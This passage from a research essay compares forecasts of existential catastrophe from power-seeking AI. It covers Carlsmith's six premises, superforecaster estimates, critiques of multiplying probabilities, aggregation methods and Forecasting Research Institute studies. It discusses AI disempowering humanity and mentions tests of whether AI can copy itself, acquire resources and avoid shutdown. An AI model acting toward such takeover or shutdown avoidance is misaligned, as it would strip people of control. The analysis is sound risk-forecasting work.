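If Carlsmith adopted the team's 5% for Disempowerment and changed nothing else, his total would fall to about 0.6%, which is below the team's overall estimate. If the team adopted his 40%, the product of its premise probabilities would rise to about 1.7%. Either change would reduce the 25-fold gap to about threefold. Swapping the estimates for any other single premise would narrow the gap much less.

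If the team also adopted Carlsmith's figure for High-impact failures, its product would reach 4.3%, close to his 5.1%. Its higher figures for the first three premises would almost offset its lower figure for Catastrophe. The difference between the products therefore comes mostly from what the team and Carlsmith expected to happen once people could build dangerous systems and wanted to use them.

These calculations assume that someone could change one answer without reconsidering the others. But an argument that persuaded Carlsmith to give Disempowerment 5% would probably also lower his figure for High-impact failures, since both depend on how well people respond when AI systems misbehave.

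If Carlsmith accepted only the more pessimistic half of the team's answers, those for the first three premises, and kept his own for the rest, his total would rise to 10.3%. This is close to the estimate of more than 10% that he adopted in May 2022.

### The invited reviewers' position

The invited reviewers agree with the superforecasters about Alignment difficulty and with Carlsmith about High-impact failures and Disempowerment. On Catastrophe, the reviewers' median is closer to Carlsmith's estimate than to the superforecasters'. The reviewers and superforecasters had read the same report and gave similar answers about the technical problem, but the reviewers were much less confident that people would contain the consequences. Differences in how the two groups were selected could explain the gap.

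The reviewers' median overall estimate of 2.75% lies between Carlsmith's 5% and the team's 1%, although none of their medians for the first five premises is lower than his estimate. Their overall median is lower than his partly because individual reviewers strongly doubted different premises. Three of the 12 reviewers gave an overall estimate between 1% and 5%, while five gave higher estimates and four gave lower ones.

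## Whether multiplying the premises gives the right total

The totals compared so far depend on how they were calculated as well as on people's beliefs. Carlsmith's 5% is the product of his six probabilities, while the superforecasters' 1% is the median of the totals they stated. Critics of the six-premise method think multiplying a long chain of probabilities makes catastrophe look too unlikely. A group's total can also change by a factor of ten depending on how its members' answers are averaged.

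### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the multiple-stage fallacy in a Facebook post. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a probability of 50%, and put Trump's chance at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

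Yudkowsky described three errors. First, forecasters may not fully assume that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably much stronger than the forecaster thought, but it is hard to imagine this surprise fully enough to raise the later probabilities as much as they should be raised. The market price for Trump's last two stages was equivalent to roughly 90% and 80%, which Yudkowsky thought would have sounded overconfident from anyone without a market to cite. Second, people prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages lowers the total whatever the subject. Third, forecasters may overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage.

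A small example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Three things can go wrong independently, each with a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in should give each failure 50%. Multiplying 50% three times gives 12.5%, but the true chance of all three failures is 36.5%, because one failure is strong evidence that the world is careless. The correct probabilities, each conditional on the earlier failures, are 50%, 82% and 89%. A forecaster who answered 50%, 65% and 70% would have updated in the right direction but by too little, and their answers would multiply to only 23%.

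Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that future technology will revive people frozen after death. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of only one route to success likely enough to matter. He had also wanted a higher estimate, and would have signed up for cryonics if he had got one. He admitted that it is difficult to update far enough on each condition. His first version also had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

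Kaufman still thought the method was generally good. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase, and he said it works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can count how many people complete each step, and nobody has such data for the AI premises. Someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time, in a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook post that a commenter quoted under Yudkowsky's post. The superforecasters therefore probably had more practice with the method than most people, though on questions that resolved much sooner.

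In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares noted that if people prefer middling answers and tend towards 50% at each of *n* steps, the total tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures, and Soares suspected that it reflected the multi-step format more than the evidence.

A preference for moderate probabilities does not explain the superforecasters' low totals. Of their 123 numerical answers in the solo round, 20 were 95% or higher and 18 were 5% or lower. Thirteen of the 18 people who gave a single number for the total put it below 1%, whereas six answers of 50% would produce about 1.6%. On High-impact failures and Disempowerment, 14 answers were 5% or lower and only one was 95% or higher. The forecasters were willing to give extreme probabilities, at least in the optimistic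 direction. They could still have failed to update on the earlier premises, which would have affected their answers on these two later premises most.

### Whether survival also needs many things to go right

Carlsmith discussed these biases in his report, but replied that using fewer premises can also mislead by hiding how many separate things have to happen. In his replies to Soares, he illustrated the need to separate events with a prediction that someone will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. He thought the AI argument needed at least three steps: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it in time.

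Carlsmith agreed that a good version of the argument should identify any common cause that links the premises. Silver, for instance, could have asked directly whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith's list of possible common causes included very rapid progress and a generally incompetent response from society. But he saw little reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when AI arrives or how well institutions work.

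Carlsmith also described his total as a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, but he doubted that such cases made up close to half of the risk. Lifland's estimates also suggest that they account for less than half. He put the six-premise total at 30% and the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%, so the other cases added only five to ten percentage points, even though he thought the format biased people towards low estimates.

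Soares's more fundamental objection was that Carlsmith treated catastrophe as the outcome that needs many conditions, when survival might need many too. He imagined an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. To illustrate the format, he gave these conditions probabilities he did not endorse, 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith's reversed argument does not address this objection, because it assumes that any one of the listed ways to avoid catastrophe is enough.

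Carlsmith replied that the result depended on whether survival required all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example. If the three conditions are independent, Soares's illustrative figures imply a 77.5% chance of catastrophe when survival requires all of them, but 5% when any one is enough.

The example of careless and careful worlds shows that correlation brings the two versions closer together. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under each structure. Each failure has a 50% chance in both columns.

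| Structure | Failures independent | Failures correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe requires all three failures | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Survival requires avoiding all three failures | 87.5% | 63.5% |

Updating properly reduces the gap from 75 points to 27 but cannot remove it. The remaining 27% consists of futures in which some things go wrong and others go right. Whether people survive in those futures is an empirical question that a forecaster has to answer before choosing which probabilities to multiply.

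If any one of the last three premises is false, that usually rules out the catastrophe by definition. For example, if misaligned AI has not permanently disempowered nearly everyone by 2070, the catastrophe that Carlsmith described has not happened by then. The superforecasters' optimism came mostly from these premises, so Soares's objection weakens their totals less than it would weaken the totals of someone relying on Incentives or Alignment difficulty. Either of those premises could be false without preventing the catastrophe, because people could build dangerous systems without strong incentives, or mishandle alignment even if it were easy.

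Lifland's version of the objection applies even to Disempowerment. In his view, people would be safe only if no one, including any newcomer, could deploy a system that takes over. He worried that the six premises lead readers to picture one system or group of systems and judge its chance of success. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance of at least one takeover would be 64%. The developers' chances would not be independent, and the premise does cover power-seeking "in aggregate", but a forecaster who pictured only one system would have given too low a figure.

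Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future overall would bring in too many other problems, including people misusing aligned AI. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) raises a similar concern about the structure of another model of AI risk, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Grossi argues that, because of how the model's layers relate, someone with no reason to prefer one set of probabilities over another should find doom more likely than it first appears.

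### Totals that do not match their premises

*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives no tally of the answers to the added question about whether the product of each forecaster's six probabilities matched their direct estimate, and the public spreadsheet has no column for those answers. But the spreadsheet includes each person's overall estimate, so readers can compare it with the product themselves.

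Of the 18 numerical totals from the solo round, 13 roughly equal the product, allowing for rounding. Most of the forecasters probably just multiplied, so their totals do not show how they would have estimated the risk directly. Non-expert 1 raised a product of 2.8% to 5%, while Non-expert 6 lowered one of 16% to 12%. AI Expert 10's total of 0.1% is about 20 times the product, but that row averages two sets of answers, and the product of averages can differ from the average of the products.

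AI Experts 4 and 9 are the most extreme cases. AI Expert 9's probabilities multiply to about 0.4%, but the stated total is 15%, about 37 times higher. AI Expert 4's multiply to about 0.007%, but the stated total is 5%, about 700 times higher. Both may have thought the product was absurdly low and replaced it with a direct judgement. If so, they are the group's clearest examples of the bias that the new question was meant to detect.

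They may instead have misread the questions. Each expert's total equals their figure for Disempowerment, which suggests that they gave an overall chance of disempowerment where the form asked for a conditional one. On this reading, AI Expert 4 saw a 7% chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070 and a 5% chance of permanent disempowerment. The probability of disempowerment given the damage would then be about 71% instead of 5%. For AI Expert 9, the same calculation gives 37.5% instead of 15%. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because their figures for Catastrophe, 6% and 10%, should then have matched their totals too.

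If the experts overrode the multiplication, their answers to the separate premises still reflect their views. If they instead misread the questions, they were much more pessimistic about Disempowerment than the spreadsheet suggests. Correcting those two answers would raise the solo median for that premise from 13.5% to 20%, which is still only half of Carlsmith's 40%.

Non-expert 10, who gave 20% for Catastrophe and "20% or around 0%" as the total, may have been unsure about the same thing. The 20% would make sense as the probability of Catastrophe if all the earlier premises are true, and the figure around 0% as the probability that all six are true.

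### Choosing an average

Even if every member of a group answers consistently, the group can have quite different totals depending on how the answers are combined. The table gives the totals from four ways of combining them. Good Judgment published the team's median total, and the rest were calculated from the spreadsheets.

| Group | Product of the premise medians | Median total | Mean total | Geometric mean of odds |
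|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited reviewers | 8.9% | 2.75% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Superforecasters, solo round | 0.9% | 0.25% | 2.6% | 0.17% |
| Superforecasters, team round | 0.2% | 1% | – | – |

In the reviewers' averages, "above 77%" is counted as 77% and "below 0.001%" as 0.001%. The geometric mean for the solo round leaves out AI Expert 2, whose total was 0.0%. The spreadsheet displays the median for that round as 0.3%.

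The product of the medians is the hardest to defend as a summary of what a group believes, because it may be far from every member's own total. Suppose three people estimate three premises, and each gives 10% to a different premise and 90% to the other two. The median for each premise is 90%, and the medians multiply to 73%, but each person's own total is 8%. The invited reviewers and the solo superforecasters show a milder form of this pattern.

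Multiplying medians can also give too low a total, as it did in the team round. Suppose one person gives two premises 90% and 20%, another gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. The medians multiply to 4%, although two of the three people's own answers multiply to 18%. Without the team's individual answers, nobody outside the project can check whether this explains the gap between 0.2% and 1%.

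The median total is a better guide to what a typical forecaster thought. A misreading or typing error by one person barely affects it, which is a big advantage with answers like those of AI Experts 4 and 9. But it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. If the five highest totals in the solo round had all been 90%, the median would still have been 0.25%.

The mean suits someone who thinks one member of the group is right but has no idea which. If you draw one of two tickets at random, one with a 1% chance of winning a prize and the other with a 49% chance, your overall chance of winning is 25%, the mean of the two. The same reasoning gives 2.6% for the solo superforecasters. But a few high answers can dominate the mean. If AI Experts 4 and 9 had given the products of their own figures, the mean would have been about 1.5%.

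The geometric mean of odds is designed to combine the considered judgements of people with different evidence. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. To combine *n* forecasts, one multiplies their odds, takes the *n*th root of the product, and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, this gives about 9%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 25.5%.

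This method treats 0.01% and 1% as far apart, while the difference between them barely affects the mean. It also responds consistently to new evidence, in that if everyone doubles their odds, the combined odds double too. Its supporters cite two large comparisons in which its predictions were more accurate than the mean or the median.

However, the method is badly suited to the solo round because it gives so much weight to tiny probabilities. A single answer of exactly zero makes the average zero. Even without AI Expert 2, the result of 0.17% depends heavily on AI Experts 1 and 8, who both gave totals far below one in a million. Also removing them raises the result to 0.7%, so the average depends on differences between probabilities too small for most people to tell apart.

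### Treating the premises as distributions

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which Bates posted under the name Froolow as a 2022 entry to the Future Fund's contest, raises some of the same issues. Bates argued that the usual estimates are misleading because they ignore uncertainty about each premise. A high probability at a later step cannot cancel out a low one, since no probability can exceed 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a total of about 1.3%, and a further step at 100% leaves the total unchanged.

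To measure the effect, Bates surveyed 42 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and the forums LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey adapted Carlsmith's premises to the contest's question about the risk once AGI exists. It dropped the 2070 deadline and separated loss of control from people deliberately using AI to cause extinction. Bates averaged the answers to each question using the geometric mean of odds, then multiplied the results to get a risk of 18.7%.

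Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by randomly picking one respondent's answer to each question and multiplying the answers. The technique came from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who used it to show that reasonable uncertainty about the origin of life makes an apparently empty universe unsurprising. About half of the artificial forecasts put the risk below 3%, and around 5% put it at 50% or more. The geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability, was 1.6%, which became the headline result.

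The ordinary mean was 9.65%, above the contest's 7% threshold for a prize, while the geometric mean was below it. One reader, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in the judging, objected that the ordinary mean was the right number for deciding what to bet or fund. Bates mildly preferred the geometric mean but thought neither average showed the more important finding, that most of the artificial forecasts were low and a few were very high.

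Bates compared this to buying a house with a 10% annual risk of fire, then learning that houses wired by one local electrician burn down half the time and houses wired by anyone else hardly ever do. A sensible buyer would find out who did the wiring. Similarly, Bates wanted funders to investigate whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, starting with whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also encourages policymakers to consider ways of expressing uncertainty other than a single probability, because there is so little empirical evidence to base one on.

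The survey shows how 42 people disagree, but the comparison with a house requires knowing how likely various kinds of world are. One respondent may answer 50% because they think the outcome is a matter of luck, and another because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible. The simulation treats these answers the same, although only the second respondent believes that investigation would show whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

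A more damaging criticism is that mixing answers at random assumes a respondent's view on one premise is unrelated to their views on the others. A reader gave the example of two people, one who gives all six premises 10% and one who gives them all 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 2.6%, because only one combination in 64 takes every answer from the second person.

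Bates acknowledged that the method was very sensitive to such correlations, but thought those in the survey were too weak to change the main conclusion. When readers asked for a comparison, Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together, without mixing answers from different respondents. This gave a mean of 17.3%, compared with 9.65% in the simulation, and a geometric mean of odds of 2.3%, compared with 1.6%.

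The same test can be applied to the answers to Carlsmith's original premises, since the mean over all possible mixtures is the product of the mean answers. For the nine invited reviewers who gave all six figures, mixing lowers the mean product from 11% to 5.6%. For the 20 superforecasters with complete answers, it falls from 1.5% to 0.9%, though much of that difference comes from Non-expert 6. In both groups, people who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others, and the simulation breaks up the sets of answers that produce high totals.

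The result also depended on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of responses to each question, as another reader had suggested, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Low-risk forecasts still outnumbered high-risk ones, but far fewer were extremely low.

Other readers returned to Soares's objection. Carlsmith's model, the only one Bates had found with explicit probabilities for each step, makes catastrophe depend on a series of conditions. Applying the same procedure to a list of conditions for survival would produce many artificial forecasts with a very low chance of survival, for the same mathematical reason. Bates replied that people who preferred such a model should publish one with numbers.

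## Other forecasting studies of the same risk

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters directly how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, in a tournament that overlapped with Good Judgment's solo round. Their median answer was about as low as the estimates based on Carlsmith's premises, though it should have been higher if a long chain of premises pushes estimates down. The institute has since studied the subject several times with different people, deadlines and definitions of disaster, so many of its figures measure something other than the risk Carlsmith described.

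### The Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They answered dozens of questions, then discussed and revised their forecasts in teams over four stages. The institute gave prizes for good explanations.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it used reciprocal scoring for distant dates. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and the experts would answer, and those who came closest got the best scores. This method rewards participants for knowing what others believe, which may have little to do with how accurately they forecast developments in AI.

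The institute asked about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. The table gives the medians that Hadshar and the institute jointly published for AI-caused catastrophe and extinction.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
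| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is close to the solo round's median of 0.3%, though the two questions differ. The tournament allowed 30 more years and did not require the cause to be power-seeking, which should raise the figure, but it left out futures in which people survive without power, which should lower it. If extinction made up only a quarter of the existential catastrophes that AI might cause, 0.38% for extinction would imply about 1.5% for existential catastrophe, still well below Carlsmith's 5% for an earlier date. The six-premise format is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the superforecasters' low totals.

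The AI experts' median probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters', but these experts were not a representative sample of their field. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader quoted the full report's finding that about 42% of all the tournament's experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

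The people who did best under reciprocal scoring gave even lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. But superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, and they are a small community whose members often discuss them together.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants for forecasts that assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, with AGI defined much like the looser test in Beckstead's contest. The 78 superforecasters who answered had earlier given a median probability of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, their medians were 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. With the same assumption, the AI experts' median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and their median for 2200 was 7%.

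Hadshar describes the superforecasters' increase as more than fourfold, but some of it may come from the wording of the follow-up question. As Hadshar quotes it, the question was about the probability of human extinction and didn't specify that AI must be the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%. Anyone who took the follow-up literally would have included the risks from nuclear war and pandemics as well as from AI.

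The 3% is still the figure most comparable to the Good Judgment team's 6% for a disastrous loss of control, because both are conditional on AGI by 2070 and run to 2200. The team's question also covered outcomes short of extinction, so its higher figure is unsurprising.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Despite their low probabilities for AI risk, they gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks.

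Estimates of such small probabilities can also depend on the response format. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of the probability of extinction roughly a millionfold. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect superforecasters less because they are more used to working with probabilities.

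### Attempts to change minds

The tournament offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants blamed poor discussion. Damien Laird doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls to examine disagreements more deeply. Another participant remembered hastily written notes, feedback that often took more than a week, and a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Because participants had barely argued with one another, their failure to change their minds is weak evidence about how good the arguments were.

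The institute ran a follow-up study in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more discussion than in the tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration" between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, some of them suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

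Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and could question AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for events that might change their minds.

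The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the most worried sceptic gave 2%, still below the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

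Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the deadlock, because each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. The notable exception was the argument that survival requires many things to go right, which the concerned group listed but the sceptics left out when they summarised the case for concern. Soares had made a similar objection to Carlsmith. The sceptics began their own case with the number of things that would have to go wrong.

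The definition of existential catastrophe also kept the sceptics' figure low. It required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%, so most of the disagreement remained.

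### Short-run and long-run disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

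Karger, the institute's research director, discussed this result in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He said the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The rule that made Carlsmith's own revision awkward also limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who starts at 0.1% cannot consistently give themselves more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

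The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

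Someone who expects that shift in 2450 has good reason to give a very low probability to permanent disempowerment by 2070, even after an AI disaster. If the Good Judgment team held similar views, the deadline may be a major reason its probability for Disempowerment was as low as 5%. The team did not forecast that premise for later centuries, so this is a guess.

The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Carlsmith's report is such an argument, which may help explain why reading it changed so few superforecasters' minds.

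A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project argued that if a long argument fails to move people with good forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough to believe. The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion, because the institute had recruited the sceptics for their low estimates. The selection was loose enough that the tournament's median superforecaster would have qualified, but it excluded superforecasters who were already worried.

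In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions to ask about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The most informative questions were about concrete harm, such as AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly. The ninefold figure is very rough because it rests on difficult judgements that only eight people made quickly.

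### Forecasts from 2026

Since 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty, so the medians don't show how widely their views differ.

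In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' medians without assuming either scenario, along with forecasts by AI models.

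| Source of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimate of 5% by 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The institute recruited the two groups differently, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried.

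The institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for this question, but it gives one for a much smaller disaster. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, and experts put it at 62%. Respondents most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI system to seek power. On this evidence, superforecasters are no more optimistic than experts about whether AI will do serious harm. The large gap between the two groups in the tournament concerned harm on a much greater scale.

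The superforecasters also do not expect AGI to arrive later than the experts do. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year is 2047. These answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by each group's median year. To count as AGI in this study, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

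The AI models' forecasts come from a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. Each figure is the median of four models' answers, and the launch version used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. For a catastrophe by 2050, their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models make new forecasts every week, searching the web and briefly explaining each forecast, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

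A model that searches the web can find people's existing forecasts, so its own forecasts are not an independent check on them. The dashboard may be more useful for tracking changes. When each model assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by about 40%. The models also forecast the chance of AI disempowering humanity, which is closer to Carlsmith's concern than a death toll, but the launch post gives no figure for it.

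### Which figures can be set beside the 1%

The table compares the Good Judgment team's overall estimate with the main figures from the other studies.

| Group | Event | Deadline | Median | Would a takeover that spared people's lives count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment team | All six premises hold | 2070 | 1% | Yes, if it is an existential catastrophe |
| Tournament superforecasters | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 0.38% | No |
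| Tournament superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | No |
| Sceptics in 2023 | AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | 0.12% | Only if the economy collapsed |
| Panel experts in 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% | No |
| AI models in 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% | No |

The tournament's 0.38% is the most suitable comparison, because it comes from a large group of superforecasters whom the institute had not selected for their views on AI. The tournament's medians were 0.03% for 2050 and 0.38% for 2100, which implies a figure between the two for Carlsmith's deadline of 2070. The team's 1% is at least two and a half times as high. The team's broader definition of catastrophe could explain the difference, as could the release of GPT-4 between the two forecasts.

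The original 21 members of the Good Judgment team had each reviewed Carlsmith's report, while tournament participants relied on their own research and their teammates' notes. Superforecasters gave low probabilities in both studies, so unfamiliarity with the detailed argument cannot fully explain their optimism.

The sceptics' 0.12% is not comparable to the 1% as an estimate of what superforecasters think, because the group was selected for low forecasts. The figures for the death of a tenth of humanity concern a different event from the one Carlsmith described. An AI system could start a pandemic that killed a billion people but left the survivors in control, and a takeover that killed no one could satisfy all six premises. The 2.13%, 5% and 12.3% can reasonably be compared with one another, but none is an upper or lower limit on Carlsmith's risk.

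Hadshar's summary of the tournament makes a doubtful comparison by listing Carlsmith's figure of about 14% for the first four premises alongside the forecasts of AI killing a tenth of humanity. The fourth premise involves misaligned AI doing a trillion dollars of damage, which could happen without anyone dying.

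## How far to trust superforecasters on these questions

Superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a low probability both when they worked through Carlsmith's premises and when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them directly. A reader with no settled view of the arguments could sensibly adopt their 1% if skill at forecasting the next year of world politics carries over to predicting what AI will do by 2070.

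### The record in geopolitical tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA funded five university teams to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The Good Judgment Project won in all four years, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* by Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), some of whom belonged to the project. Each year the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams. People who top a ranking by luck usually do worse the next time, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* found that the superforecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports a Brier score of 0.146 for their combined forecasts, a quarter lower than the 0.195 of regular forecasters.

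The project also randomly assigned people to forecast alone or in teams, and the teams were more accurate every year. This is a reason to prefer the team round's 1% to the solo round's 0.3%.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified material. It comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who cited an unnamed participant in the project. IARPA's own later comparison, by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, covered 139 questions and found the Good Judgment Project's best method 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market in which analysts traded on the same events.

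That method pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, so its result does not isolate the superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The researchers chose it as the best method after seeing the scores, although they said several others came within 2% of it. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that the plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse. Much of the 34.7% may therefore come from how the project combined forecasts.

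In *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two senior staff members at Good Judgment, largely conceded the point. They wrote that the company had no data comparing superforecasters directly with the analysts, and that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion. They offered an indirect comparison instead. The winning method had beaten the analysts' prediction market, and the following year a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as that method. This makes it likely that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market too, but the two results come from different years and different questions. The project's margin of 35% to 72% over the four rival research teams is less disputable.

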